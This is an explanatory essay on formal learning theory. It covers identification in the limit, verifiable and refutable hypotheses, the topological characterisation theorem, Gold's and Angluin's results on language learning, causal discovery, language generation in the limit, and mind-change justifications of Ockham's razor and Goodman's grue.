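# Judging inference methods by convergence to the truth: learning theory, Ockham's razor and causal structure

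## What does it mean to judge a method by whether it reaches the truth?

Formal learning theory uses mathematics to study an old philosophical problem, how an inquirer should draw general conclusions from limited observations. The philosophers, logicians and computer scientists who work on it study rules for getting from data to answers, and they judge each rule by whether it would end up with the true answer, whatever the truth turned out to be. The learner may be a scientist, a research community or a computer program. All that matters is which conclusion it would draw from each possible body of evidence.

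The problem goes back at least to David Hume, who pointed out in the eighteenth century that no generalisation beyond the evidence is certain and concluded that such generalisations rest only on custom and habit. Schulte (2001), in *Means-Ends Epistemology*, describes the traditional reply as a search for an "inductive logic", a set of pure norms for reasoning from evidence. John Maynard Keynes and Rudolf Carnap pursued this search, and present-day Bayesians, who represent beliefs as probabilities and revise them by a fixed formula, are among their successors. Learning theorists accept Hume's point about certainty and ask what a method can achieve without it.

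### Questions, data streams and methods

The standard teaching example, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), is an ornithologist who examines one raven after another to find out whether all ravens are black.

Her *question* is a set of answers, exactly one of which is true in each situation she regards as possible. Here the answers are "all ravens are black" and "some raven is not black". Her observations arrive one at a time and form an endless sequence, called a *data stream*. She will examine only finitely many ravens, but the sequence is endless because she could always have examined one more. Her background assumptions determine which data streams are possible. In this problem, every endless sequence of black and nonblack ravens is possible, and exactly one of them contains only black ravens.

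A *method* is a rule that takes any finite body of data and returns an answer or suspends judgement. Because the rule covers data that never arrive as well as data that do, one can work out how it would fare in situations other than the actual one. A method *converges* to an answer on a data stream if, from some observation onward, it returns only that answer. It succeeds if, on every possible data stream, it converges to the answer that is true on that stream. A question is *solvable in the limit* if some method succeeds in this sense. The stage at which the method settles on the true answer may differ from one stream to the next, and the method need not signal when it has reached that stage.

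The example ignores the possibility that a white raven lives and dies unseen, which would make "all ravens are black" false even though every observed raven was black. Learning theorists usually set this case aside by reading the answers as claims only about ravens that are eventually observed. Without that reading, two situations with different true answers could produce the same data stream. Any method would then give the same answers in both situations and fail in at least one of them.

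### The bold method and the sceptical method

The ornithologist could use a bold method or a sceptical one. The bold method returns "all ravens are black" once the first black raven appears, and switches permanently to "some raven is not black" if a nonblack one appears. The sceptical method returns only what the observations entail, so it returns "some raven is not black" once a nonblack raven appears and otherwise suspends judgement.

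| Situation | Bold method | Sceptical method |
|---|---|---|
| Every raven is black | Right from the first bird onward | Suspends judgement for ever |
| The first nonblack raven is bird number *k* | Wrong for *k* − 1 birds, then right for good | No answer for *k* − 1 birds, then right for good |

The bold method converges to the truth in every possible situation. The sceptical method fails to converge only when all ravens are black and, unlike the bold method, never returns a falsehood. If the first white raven is bird number ten thousand, the bold method gives the wrong answer 9,999 times in a row. But the sceptical method does not reach the truth any sooner, because if a nonblack raven exists, both methods reach the truth when the first one is observed.

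The comparison generalises. Schulte says that one method *dominates* another if it converges to the truth wherever the other does and in at least one further situation, and that every method that fails anywhere is dominated by some other method. If a method fails on some data stream, we can alter it to return the answer that is true on that stream for as long as the data match the stream, and otherwise leave it unchanged. Any other stream eventually departs from this one, and from then on the altered method behaves exactly like the old one. The altered method therefore converges to the truth on this stream and wherever the old one did. Changing the sceptical method in this way along the stream of black ravens produces the bold method.

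That is a strong argument against the sceptic, but it gives little reason to choose the bold method over others that converge. For example, a method that returns "some raven is not black" until it has received a million black ravens, and only then switches, also converges to the truth in every situation. Wesley Salmon objected that success in the long run is compatible with any behaviour in the short run, and concluded that we need pure norms of rationality after all. Schulte answers that the inquirer can have other aims besides reaching the truth, such as reaching it early and seldom changing her mind, and that these aims rule out many methods. Convergence by itself is better understood as a minimum requirement.

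### "No bell tolls"

Suppose all ravens are black. Then the bold method has been right since the first bird, but the ornithologist who follows it never learns that it is right.

Suppose a device is meant to light up once the method has reached its final answer. If all ravens are black, it must light up at some point, say after bird *n*. In another possible situation, the first *n* birds are also black but the next one is white. The device would light up after bird *n* there too, one bird before the method abandons its answer. No device can avoid this error, because the first *n* observations are the same in both situations. The problem affects only the answer that all ravens are black, because once a white raven has appeared, the ornithologist knows for certain that this answer is false.

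Learning theorists like to express this by quoting the American philosopher William James, who wrote that for the empiricist "no bell in us tolls to let us know for certain" when we have the truth. In his 1896 address *The Will to Believe*, James distinguished "absolutists", who think that people can attain the truth and know when they have, from "empiricists", who think that people may attain it but cannot infallibly know when. On the empiricist view, he argued, it is idle to preach a duty of waiting for the bell. He also called irrational any rule of thinking that would absolutely prevent him from acknowledging some kind of truth if it were really there. The sceptical method is such a rule, since it never lets the ornithologist conclude that all ravens are black.

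James was defending religious faith, though, and was much more cautious about scientific questions. He thought that hardly anything in science forces a decision, so anyone who wants to avoid mistakes is wise to keep a "skeptical balance." An ornithologist with no deadline could therefore cite him in favor of either boldness or caution. His distinction between a guarantee about a method and certainty about its current answer still applies in learning theory. The ornithologist can prove that the bold method will settle on the truth, even though she may never be able to say that it has.

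### Ends and means

The objection to the sceptical method is that the ornithologist wants an answer to her question, and in one situation she herself regards as possible, the method will never supply it. This objection doesn't depend on a canon of rationality or on a principle that nature is uniform. It is consistent with the possibility that the next raven is white, however many black ones have come before. If her sole aim is never to assert a falsehood, the objection has no force, and the sceptical method suits her perfectly. James similarly observed that, for belief in general, "Know the truth" and "avoid error" are separate commandments, and that a person who puts avoiding error first will lead a different intellectual life from one who puts knowing the truth first.

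This is a *means-ends* assessment, which recommends a method to someone with a given aim, question and background assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such recommendations to Immanuel Kant's hypothetical imperatives, which direct people to the means to their chosen ends, as opposed to his categorical imperatives, which bind people whatever they want. Much of the philosophy of induction has offered categorical rules, for instance that a reasoner should hold on to a universal generalisation until a counterexample refutes it. A learning theorist treats such a rule as one more candidate method and checks whether following it leads to the truth. This rule does so in the case of the ravens, because it amounts to the bold method, but in other problems it can leave an inquirer stuck with a false hypothesis for ever.

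The verdicts therefore change with the assumptions. If the ornithologist knew that any nonblack raven would turn up among the first hundred birds, a hundred black ones would entail that all ravens are black, and the sceptical method would succeed as well. In his review of Kevin Kelly's *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, the 1996 book that set out much of the theory, Patrick Suppes identifies this relativity as one of the book's basic ideas. He calls it very Kantian in spirit, because Kelly takes a scientist's assumptions as a priori and assesses methods relative to them. The theory itself cannot establish that the assumptions are true. If an assistant is painting the white ravens black before handing them over, the proof that the bold method succeeds is still valid but is of no use to the ornithologist.

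Kelly, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, traces the underlying idea of justification to theoretical computer science, where the best defence of a procedure is a proof that no other procedure could do better. No method for answering the raven question can guarantee that it will never have to reverse its answer. Kelly thinks this fact justifies a method that sometimes reverses its answer, whereas most philosophers have treated the uncertainty of induction as an argument for scepticism that they must somehow defeat.

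### From Peirce to Kelly

This idea predates its mathematical formulation. Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of American pragmatism, held that inquiry can settle on the truth as evidence accumulates, even if it never yields certainty.

Hans Reichenbach used this idea to defend his "straight rule", which estimates an event's long-run frequency by its frequency so far. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, for example, the estimate for heads is 0.6. If the observed frequencies approach a fixed limit, so do the estimates, because they are the observed frequencies. If there is no limit, there is no right answer to find. Reichenbach thought this rule was enough because he believed that all inductive inference reduces to estimating probabilities.

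In 1963 his student Hilary Putnam used the standard of convergence to criticize Carnap, who had hoped to define a "degree of confirmation", a number measuring how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam argued that any computable rule of this type must miss some computable pattern in the data. Sterkenburg accepts that conclusion in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2017) but disputes Putnam's further claim that a different sort of method avoids the problem.

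Two years later Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold each published a paper on procedures that may revise their output several times before settling. Computability theory had normally required a procedure to halt with its answer. *How to Tackle an Extremely Hard Learning Problem* (Lin and Zhang 2018) explains that Putnam and Gold in effect dropped this requirement but still demanded a correct final answer in every case, a standard that problems too hard for the old one could still meet. This standard is the solvability defined above, also called identification in the limit.

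*Language Identification in the Limit* (Gold, 1967) applied this standard to grammar. One language in a class of possible languages is the real one, and a learner receives information about it in a fixed way. The languages correspond to the ornithologist's possible situations, and the information corresponds to her birds. Gold proved that for some quite modest classes of languages, no learner who receives only example sentences is guaranteed to settle on the real language.

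Philosophers of science began using this machinery in the 1980s. In *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth*, Kelly and Glymour (1989) asked when scientific inquiry eventually answers every clear question, and distinguished two standards for doing so. The stricter standard requires a theorist to possess the complete truth all at once at some point. The weaker one requires only that the theorist eventually settle on the correct verdict for each sentence in their language, which can happen at different times for different sentences, so there may never be a time when every verdict is correct. They also examined how a richer language for stating hypotheses makes convergence harder.

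### Learning causes without experiments

Clark Glymour was also interested in causation, and in 1993 he published an influential book with Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines on inferring causes from statistical data. The book applied the learning-theoretic approach to what is probably its hardest problem.

A *causal graph* is a diagram in which arrows run from each direct cause to its effect and never form a loop. For example, a seaside town might record the temperature, ice cream sales and the number of swimmers who get into difficulty each day. Hot weather leads people to buy ice cream and to swim, so one arrow runs from temperature to sales and another from temperature to accidents. Sales and accidents rise and fall together, but no arrow joins them, which means that stopping ice cream sales would not prevent accidents.

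The town could check this by closing the van on randomly chosen days. In many cases such an experiment would cost too much or be unethical, so researchers have only records of what happened without one. The question is then which graph is true. The data stream is the growing set of records, and a method is a rule that returns a graph for each finite set of records.

In one idealised case, the data are a growing list of correlations between variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a method that always picks a graph with as few arrows as are needed to explain the list converges to an "empirically adequate" graph. Such a graph fits all the correlations, but some of its arrows may be wrong.

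This gap is the same problem as the unseen white raven. People who sleep badly tend to be anxious, but records of sleep and anxiety alone fit a graph with an arrow from sleep to anxiety as well as one with the arrow reversed. Researchers commonly accept such ties and count a method as successful if it finds the right group of tied graphs. Lin and Zhang show that this is not enough, because two graphs from different groups can still produce exactly the same probabilities for everything observable. Any method then gives the same answers with the same chances whichever graph is true, so if it converges to the truth in one case, it fails to in the other. Real records are also random samples, so an unusual run of days does not refute a graph the way one white raven refutes the claim that all ravens are black.

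Researchers have mostly responded by adding assumptions that exclude the awkward cases. The best known of these assumptions is *faithfulness*, roughly that the data contain no coincidental independences. Researchers still haven't settled which assumptions to use. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, find many algorithms for learning causal graphs but few principles for choosing between them. Researchers compare algorithms by whether the data could in principle reveal the graph, whether the algorithm finds it as the sample grows, and how well the algorithm scores on benchmark tests. Each comparison relies on assumptions, often untestable, about how the data arose, and Kugler and colleagues argue that the field has no shared standard for weighing them. Lin and Zhang prefer not to make the problem easier by adding assumptions. They would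 find the strongest form of convergence that some method can still achieve and require every method to achieve it.

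## Which questions can be answered in the limit?

Lin and Zhang want to require the strongest form of convergence that some method can achieve, so they need to know which forms are achievable. Learning theorists have worked out exactly when a question can be answered in the limit, meaning that some method settles on the truth in every possible situation. This depends on how finite evidence bears on each of the question's answers.

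### Verifiable and refutable hypotheses

A hypothesis is *verifiable* if finite evidence will eventually establish it whenever it is true, and *refutable* if finite evidence will eventually rule it out whenever it is false. Evidence establishes a hypothesis when the hypothesis is true in every possible situation that fits the evidence, and rules it out when it is false in all of them. Both properties therefore depend on the inquirer's background assumptions.

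"Some raven is not black" is verifiable, because if it is true, a nonblack raven will turn up. It is not refutable, because no finite number of black ravens rules it out, even if it is false. Its negation, "All ravens are black", is refutable but not verifiable. "The first raven is black" is both verifiable and refutable, since one observation settles it. In general, a hypothesis is verifiable exactly when its negation is refutable, because evidence that establishes one rules out the other.

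Karl Popper held that a scientific hypothesis must be capable of conflicting with some conceivable observation. Refutability is stricter, because it requires that some finite evidence contradict the hypothesis whenever it is false. "The first raven is black and some later raven is not" passes Popper's test, since a white first raven would contradict it. But it is not refutable, because if all ravens are black, it is false and no finite evidence will ever contradict it.

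### The connection with topology

The disjunction of a list of verifiable hypotheses, which is the hypothesis that at least one of them is true, is also verifiable, even if the list is infinite. If the disjunction is true, then some hypothesis on the list is true, and the evidence that eventually establishes that hypothesis also establishes the disjunction.

A conjunction of finitely many verifiable hypotheses is also verifiable. If they are all true, the evidence establishes each one at some stage, and by the latest of these stages it has established them all. An infinite conjunction may not be verifiable, because there may be no latest stage. For example, "raven 1 is black", "raven 2 is black" and so on are each verifiable, but their conjunction, "all ravens are black", is not.

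These rules are the axioms of topology, a branch of mathematics that studies nearness and continuity without measuring distances. A topology on a set of points classifies some of its subsets as *open*. The axioms require the empty set, the whole set, any union of open sets, and the overlap of any finite number of open sets to be open. If the points are the possible situations, and each hypothesis is represented by the set of situations in which it is true, then the verifiable hypotheses satisfy the axioms for open sets. The empty set represents a contradiction, which is verifiable because it is never true. Refutable hypotheses correspond to *closed* sets, which are the complements of open ones.

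With this translation, the evidence need not be a list of birds. *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2016) describes a physicist who measures a quantity more and more precisely. Each measurement confines the quantity to an interval. "The quantity is greater than 2" is verifiable, because if it is true, a precise enough measurement will exclude 2 and everything below it, even if the value is only 2.001. "The quantity is exactly 2" is refutable but not verifiable, since every interval around 2 contains other numbers.

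### Two hypotheses about swans

Many hypotheses are neither verifiable nor refutable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an inquirer knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. She observes one swan after another, but any finite number of observations fits both hypotheses. If she has seen 100 white swans and 50 black ones, either the white ones or the black ones may be the exceptions.

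The rule that works for ravens is to adopt a generalisation and keep it until the evidence contradicts it. Suppose the inquirer applies this rule to "all but finitely many swans are white" and then sees only black swans for ever. At any point she has seen only finitely many exceptions, so the evidence never contradicts her hypothesis and she never gives it up, although it is false.

A different rule does work. She starts with either hypothesis and switches to the other only when more than 70% of the swans observed so far have the other colour. If all but finitely many swans are black, the white ones run out and the share of black swans rises towards 100%. Eventually it stays above 70%, and from then on she says that all but finitely many swans are black. For example, if she sees 100 white swans and then only black ones, she switches at the 234th black swan, even though everything she has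 seen is still compatible with the hypothesis she abandons.

### The characterisation theorem

She can solve this question, although neither answer is refutable, because each answer is equivalent to an endless disjunction of refutable claims. "All but finitely many swans are white" means that no swan is black, or at most one is, or at most two are, and so on. If "at most three swans are black" is false, a fourth black swan will turn up.

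Learning theorists have proved that this pattern is general. A collection is *countable* if its members can be put in a numbered list, finite or endless. A question with countably many answers is solvable in the limit if and only if each answer is a countable disjunction of refutable hypotheses. The theorem applies when a situation is a complete data stream, as in the raven and swan problems.

For one direction, suppose that each answer breaks up into countably many refutable pieces. Since there are countably many answers, all their pieces can be put into a single list. The list starts with the first piece of the first answer, then has the second piece of the first answer and the first piece of the second, and so on, so that every piece appears. At each stage, the method finds the first piece on the list that the data have not refuted and returns the answer it belongs to.

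The method succeeds in every possible situation. The true answer has at least one true piece, so the list has a first true piece, number *k*. The pieces before it are false and refutable, so the data eventually refute each one. Since there are only *k* − 1 of them, they have all been refuted by some stage. From then on, piece *k* is the first unrefuted piece, because the data never refute a true hypothesis. The method therefore settles on the true answer, the one that contains piece *k*.

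For the other direction, suppose that some method succeeds in every possible situation, and let *A* be one of the answers. For each number *n*, let *S*ₙ be the hypothesis consisting of the data streams on which the method returns *A* at stage *n* and at every later stage.

- *A* is the disjunction of *S*₁, *S*₂, *S*₃ and so on. If *A* is true, the method settles on *A* by some stage, so one of these hypotheses is true. If one of them is true, the method converges to *A*, and since the method always converges to the truth, *A* is true.
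- Each *S*ₙ is refutable. If *S*ₙ is false, then at stage *n* or later the method returns something other than *A*. What it returns at that stage depends only on the data so far, so those data rule out *S*ₙ.

Hence *A* is a countable disjunction of refutable hypotheses, which completes the proof.

The first half of the proof supplies a method for any solvable question. For the swans, one can list the pieces in the order "no black swans", "no white swans", "at most one black swan", "at most one white swan", and so on. The first unrefuted piece then always belongs to the colour in the majority so far, with ties going to white, and the method gives that colour as its answer. After 100 white swans, it switches at the 101st black one, whereas the 70% rule switches at the 234th. Both rules converge to the truth, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

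Part of Popper's picture of science survives the theorem. The hypotheses scientists care about need not be refutable, but each must be a disjunction of refutable versions, which scientists can try in turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's view that researchers add auxiliary hypotheses to a general programme to get claims they can test.

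### Questions that no method can solve

The swan question depends heavily on the assumption that there are only finitely many swans of one of the two colours. Without it, any endless sequence of black and white swans is possible, and we can ask whether the number of black swans is finite or infinite.

No method solves this question, because an adversary who knows the method can choose swans that make it fail. The adversary presents white swans until the method returns "finitely many", then presents one black swan, and then repeats the process. If the method eventually stops returning "finitely many", the white swans go on for ever, so the number of black swans is finite and the method does not converge to the right answer. If the method always comes back to "finitely many", the adversary presents infinitely many black swans, so the method returns the wrong answer infinitely often.

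"Finitely many swans are black" is still a countable disjunction of refutable hypotheses, the same ones as before, but "infinitely many swans are black" is not. The theorem requires both answers to meet this condition, so the question is not solvable in the limit. An inquirer can still have a one-sided guarantee. Suppose she says "finitely many" whenever the latest swan is white and suspends judgement whenever it is black. She converges to "finitely many" if it is true and otherwise never settles on either answer. Baltag and colleagues call a hypothesis *verifiable in the limit* if some method has this guarantee for it. A two-answer question is solvable in the limit exactly when both answers are verifiable in the limit.

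Mathematicians had long classified sets by how one builds them from open sets, in a scheme called the Borel hierarchy. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* matches the lowest levels of the hierarchy to what an inquirer can achieve. With every sequence of swans possible, the levels look like this:

| Hypothesis | Verifiable? | Refutable? | What some method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first swan is black | Yes | Yes | A certain verdict after one bird |
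| Some swan is black | Yes | No | Certainty if it is true |
| No swan is black | No | Yes | Certainty if it is false |
| Exactly two swans are black | No | No | The right verdict in the limit, whether it is true or false |
| Finitely many swans are black | No | No | Convergence to it exactly if it is true |
| Infinitely many swans are black | No | No | Convergence to its negation exactly if it is false |

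A question can also be unsolvable because it has too many answers. To converge to an answer, a method must return it on at least one finite body of data. If there are only countably many finite bodies of data, the method can return only countably many answers. The physicist who records ever narrower intervals with fractions as endpoints therefore cannot solve "What is the exact value?", because the real numbers are not countable. She can still solve "Is the value exactly 2?" by answering yes until an interval excludes 2, and no after that.

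### Pieces that do not overlap

The refutable pieces in the swan example overlap. If exactly two swans are black, then "at most two", "at most three" and every later claim in the series are all true. Baltag and colleagues prove that one can always choose mutually exclusive pieces if each may be the conjunction of a verifiable hypothesis and a refutable one. For example, "exactly two swans are black" combines the verifiable "at least two are black" with the refutable "at most two are black". It is not refutable at the outset, because if no swans are black, two black ones might still appear later, however many swans we have seen. But once two black swans have appeared, a third refutes it.

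When the pieces exclude each other, the inquirer can replace her question with a more detailed one that is also solvable. If she wants to know which colour has only finitely many swans, for example, she can ask which colour it is and exactly how many swans have it. Answering the detailed question also answers the original one.

The version of Baltag and colleagues also applies when a situation is a state of the world that doesn't fix the order in which evidence arrives. Suppose the unknown is a whole number, 0 or greater, and the evidence consists only of upper bounds on it, the tightest of which will eventually turn up. An inquirer who always guesses the lowest bound so far will settle on the truth. But "the number is 5" is not refutable, because if the number is 7, the only bounds that turn up are "at most 7", "at most 8" and so on, which are all consistent with 5. It also can't be split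 into smaller refutable claims, since it is true in only one state. But it is the conjunction of "at most 5", which is verifiable, and "at least 5", which is refutable.

The original theorem still holds for this problem if we describe situations as data streams. "The number is 5" then divides into refutable claims such as "the bound 5 appears by stage 10, and no smaller bound ever appears".

### Putnam's trial-and-error machines

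The characterisation theorem places no limit on the inquirer's computing power. The method in the proof has to recognise when the data refute a piece, and there may be no computer program that can do this. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) worked out what happens when the method must be a computer program.

Putnam's machines answer yes-or-no questions about numbers. They may revise an answer any finite number of times, whereas an ordinary decision procedure gives one answer and stops. Putnam pointed out that if we always trust the latest answer, we make only finitely many mistakes and end up with the right answer.

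No ordinary procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually stop. A trial-and-error machine can settle on the right answer by printing "no", running the program, and printing "yes" if the program stops. It changes its answer at most once.

Putnam proved that a trial-and-error machine exists for a property exactly when one can express both the property and its negation in the form "there is a number *a* such that, for every number *b*, *R* holds", where *R* is a relation that a computer can check for any particular numbers. For each *a*, the claim that *R* holds for every *b* is refutable, since a single counterexample rules it out. The full statement is therefore a countable disjunction of refutable claims. Putnam's condition is the same as the one in the characterisation theorem, except that it also requires that a computer can check each instance.

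His proof also resembles the search through a list of pieces. For each value of *a* there are two refutable claims. One, if true, would show that the number has the property, and the other would show that it does not. The machine finds the first value of *a* for which it has a counterexample to exactly one of the two claims, and prints the answer that the other claim would establish. As it checks more values of *b*, it refutes more of the false claims, and eventually its answer stops changing.

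### Gold's theorem on learning languages

Gold's problem of identifying the real language from a class of possible ones is the best-known case in which the form of the evidence makes a question unsolvable. He treated a language as a set of strings of symbols, such as all grammatical sentences. In one version, the learner receives only *positive examples*, which are strings from the real language. They may come in any order and may repeat, but every string in the language must eventually appear. A class is *learnable from positive examples* if a single learner would settle on the right language whichever member of the class is real and whatever order the examples come in.

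The class of all finite languages is learnable in this sense. The learner guesses that the language consists of exactly the strings seen so far. Once every string has appeared, this guess is right and never changes.

Gold proved that adding even one infinite language to this class makes it unlearnable. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) notes that, as a result, many familiar classes are not learnable. One is the class of regular languages, which are the languages that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise.

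The argument again uses an adversary. Let *L* be the infinite language, with strings *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ and so on, and take any learner that succeeds on every finite language.

1. The adversary presents *w*₁ over and over. If this went on for ever, it would be a complete presentation of the language that contains only *w*₁, so the learner must at some point guess that language.
2. As soon as the learner does so, the adversary presents *w*₂ over and over. By the same reasoning, the learner must at some point guess the language that contains just *w*₁ and *w*₂.
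3. The adversary then moves on to *w*₃, and continues in this way for ever.

The resulting sequence contains every string of *L* and no others, so it is a valid presentation of *L*. But the learner guesses a new finite language in every round, so it never settles on *L*.

Baltag and colleagues give a simpler example with the same structure. Suppose the unknown is either a whole number or infinity, and the evidence consists only of lower bounds. If we exclude infinity, guessing the highest bound so far converges to the truth. If infinity is possible, no method is guaranteed to converge to the truth, because any finite set of lower bounds fits both infinity and every sufficiently large whole number.

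The difficulty disappears if the learner also receives *negative examples*, strings labelled as not belonging to the language. The hypothesis that the real language is *L* is then refutable, because any other language differs from *L* on some string, and the learner will eventually see that string's label. By the characterisation theorem, every countable class of languages is learnable from such data. The learner can always guess the first language on a list that the data have not refuted.

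Gold was partly interested in how children learn to speak, and cognitive scientists have often cited his theorem to argue that children must be born with some knowledge of language, since parents seldom tell them which sentences are ungrammatical. The theorem implies that a learner guaranteed to succeed from positive examples alone must rule out some regular languages from the start. But it doesn't show what rules them out, which might be a general tendency in how people learn rather than knowledge specific to language.

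### Angluin's condition

In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes of languages can be learned from positive examples. The danger for a learner is overgeneralising. If its guess is too small, some later example will fall outside it, but if its guess properly contains the real language, no positive example will ever contradict it.

Angluin's condition is that each language *L* in the class has a *telltale*, a finite set of strings from *L* that no proper subset of *L* in the class contains in full. Once the learner has seen every string in the telltale, it can guess *L* without the risk that the true language is a proper subset of *L*.

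If every language in a countable class has a telltale, the learner can list the languages and always guess the first one that contains all the examples so far and whose telltale has already appeared. The real language eventually meets both requirements and continues to meet them. Suppose a different language *M* comes earlier on the list. If *M* lacks some string of the real language, that string will eventually appear and rule out *M*. Otherwise *M* properly contains the real language, so the telltale of *M* must include a string outside the real language, because no language in the class can contain that whole telltale and be properly contained in *M*. That string never appears, so the learner never guesses *M*.

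If some language *L* in the class has no telltale, Gold's adversary can defeat any learner. Whatever finite part of *L* the learner has seen, the class includes a smaller language that contains that part and is contained in *L*. The adversary presents this smaller language until the learner guesses it, adds the next string of *L*, and repeats the process forever with another smaller language that fits everything presented so far. The learner sees every string of *L* but never settles on it.

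A finite language is its own telltale, so the class of all finite languages is learnable. The infinite language in Gold's unlearnable class has no telltale, because any finite set of its strings is itself a language in the class. If the learner must be a computer program, it also needs a single procedure that, given any language in the class, lists the strings of its telltale.

Whether a class meets the condition can depend on small details. Angluin studied languages described by a pattern of letters in which certain blocks may repeat. Lange and colleagues report that the class is learnable if each such block must occur at least once. Any given string then belongs to only finitely many of the languages, and Angluin showed that this is always enough for learnability. If a block may be left out, the class is not learnable unless the alphabet has only one letter.

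Baltag and colleagues derive a topological version of Angluin's condition from their own theorem. The question "Which state is the actual one?" is solvable in the limit exactly when there are countably many states and each state *s* has a telltale. A telltale for *s* is a finite set of observations, all true in *s*, such that any other state where they are all true also has a true observation that is false in *s*.

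### Generating a language without identifying it

In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's positive examples but changed the goal, with large language models in mind. From some point on, the learner must always produce new strings that belong to the real language, but it need not know which language that is. They proved that this is possible for every countable list of infinite languages. One example is the list of all endless arithmetic progressions of whole numbers, including negative ones, where some progressions have a first element and others run in both directions. No learner can always identify the right progression, because the set of all whole numbers has no telltale. Any finite set of numbers also fits the progression that starts at its smallest member and goes up by one. But a learner that has seen 5 and 11 can safely produce 17, 23,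 29 and so on, since every progression that contains 5 and 11 also contains these. For lists in general, the learner examines a growing initial part of the list, keeps only the languages that fit the examples and are contained in every earlier language that fits, and generates from the last one kept. Eventually this is always the real language or a part of it, but the learner may end up using an ever narrower part. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) shows that a large family of generators cannot cover the whole language without errors unless the class of languages is also learnable in Gold's sense. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) studies learners with limited memory. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a detector that has seen only correct strings can learn to tell whether a generator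 makes errors only if the class is learnable in Gold's sense. If the detector also sees labelled examples of incorrect strings, detection is possible for every countable list.

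## Does aiming at the truth favour simpler hypotheses?

Salmon objected that convergence to the truth permits any behaviour in the short run, and Schulte replied that an inquirer can have other aims too. The most fruitful has been to reach the truth with as few changes of mind as possible. This aim rules out denying that all ravens are black until one has seen a million black ones, and in many problems it leaves only methods that follow Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses.

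Philosophers have found Ockham's razor hard to justify. Kelly (2007), in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, states the difficulty as a dilemma. If we already know that the truth is simple, we do not need the razor, and if we do not know this, nothing seems to entitle us to assume it. The razor recommends simple hypotheses however complicated the truth is, so it cannot indicate where the truth lies. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, compares it to a thermometer with no mercury. Kelly defends the razor on the grounds that it keeps an inquirer on the most direct route to the truth, wherever the truth may be.

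### Counting changes of mind

A method makes a *mind change* when it drops one answer for another. Moving from suspended judgement to an answer does not count. The bold method, which says that all ravens are black until a nonblack one appears, makes at most one mind change. A method that says "some raven is not black" until it has seen a million black ravens can make two, because it switches to "all ravens are black" after the millionth and must switch back if a nonblack raven then appears. Waiting longer would not help. Any method that starts with "some raven is not black" must eventually conclude that all ravens are black if only black ravens appear, or it would never reach the truth when all ravens are black. A nonblack raven could still appear after that and force a second mind change.

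Schulte compares convergent methods by the largest number of mind changes each could need in any possible situation, and prefers those for which this number is smallest. He does not use the dominance test that counts against the sceptic, because for mind changes that test rewards endless delay. However many black ravens the ornithologist waits for before she generalises, waiting for one more would never add a mind change, and it would avoid one if that raven was white. Every method that ever concludes "all ravens are black" would therefore be dominated by a more hesitant one. On Schulte's worst-case comparison, the bold method and its hesitant variants all need exactly one change, so hesitation brings no advantage.

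Waiting brings no penalty either, so an ornithologist who has seen only black ravens may still say nothing. To exclude needless waiting, Schulte adds a requirement of speed: no other convergent method may reach the truth at least as early in every situation and earlier in some. Only the bold method meets both requirements. He states the result for a physicist who wants to know whether a certain particle exists, assuming that some experiment would eventually detect the particle if it existed. Until an experiment detects it, the only method that meets both requirements says that the particle does not exist.

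### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour word "grue" to show how hard it is to say which generalisations we should trust. In a version with numbered emeralds, an emerald is *grue(3)* if it is green and among the first two examined, or blue and examined later. Other numbers work the same way, so if all emeralds are grue(1,000), the first 999 are green and the rest are blue. If the first hundred emeralds examined are green, they fit this hypothesis as well as they fit the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. Goodman asked why we should prefer the hypothesis that all are green.

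Suppose the inquirer knows that either all emeralds are green or all are grue(*t*) for some number *t*, and wants to know which. If she says "all green" until a blue emerald appears, she changes her mind at most once, because she can work out *t* from the position of the first blue emerald.

Now suppose she sees one green emerald and says that all emeralds are grue(3). The second and third emeralds are green, which refutes her. She may try grue(10) next, and then grue(20), but if green emeralds keep coming she must eventually say that all emeralds are green, because that may be the truth. Then a blue emerald can turn up and force another change, making at least two in all. Schulte proves that saying "all green" until a blue emerald appears is the only convergent method that avoids needless delay and minimises the number of mind changes in the worst case.

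This argument does not rely on "green" being a more natural word than "grue". Goodman also defined *bleen*, which reverses the colours, so that a bleen(3) emerald is blue if it is among the first two and green if someone examines it later. People who grew up with these words would describe a run of green emeralds like this:

| Emerald | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our description | green | green | green | green |
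| Their description | grue | grue | bleen | bleen |

To people who describe colours as "grue" and "bleen", "all emeralds are green" sounds irregular, since it means that emeralds are grue at first and bleen afterwards. But a green third emerald refutes "all emeralds are grue(3)" in either language, and every method makes the same number of mind changes in both.

The argument favours different hypotheses depending on the list of possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in some versions of the riddle the same reasoning favours grue. To construct one, suppose the inquirer knows that emeralds follow the grue(3) pattern either for ever or up to some point, after which all of them are green. After seeing two green emeralds, she should say that all emeralds are grue(3), since she will then change her mind at most once, if the pattern breaks. If she instead says that all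 are green, she may have to change her mind twice, first to grue(3) if the third emerald and those after it are blue, and again if a later one is green. So the argument answers Goodman's worry about vocabulary, but a follower of Goodman can raise a similar worry about background assumptions by asking why we take the first list of possibilities seriously and not the second.

### What makes a hypothesis simpler

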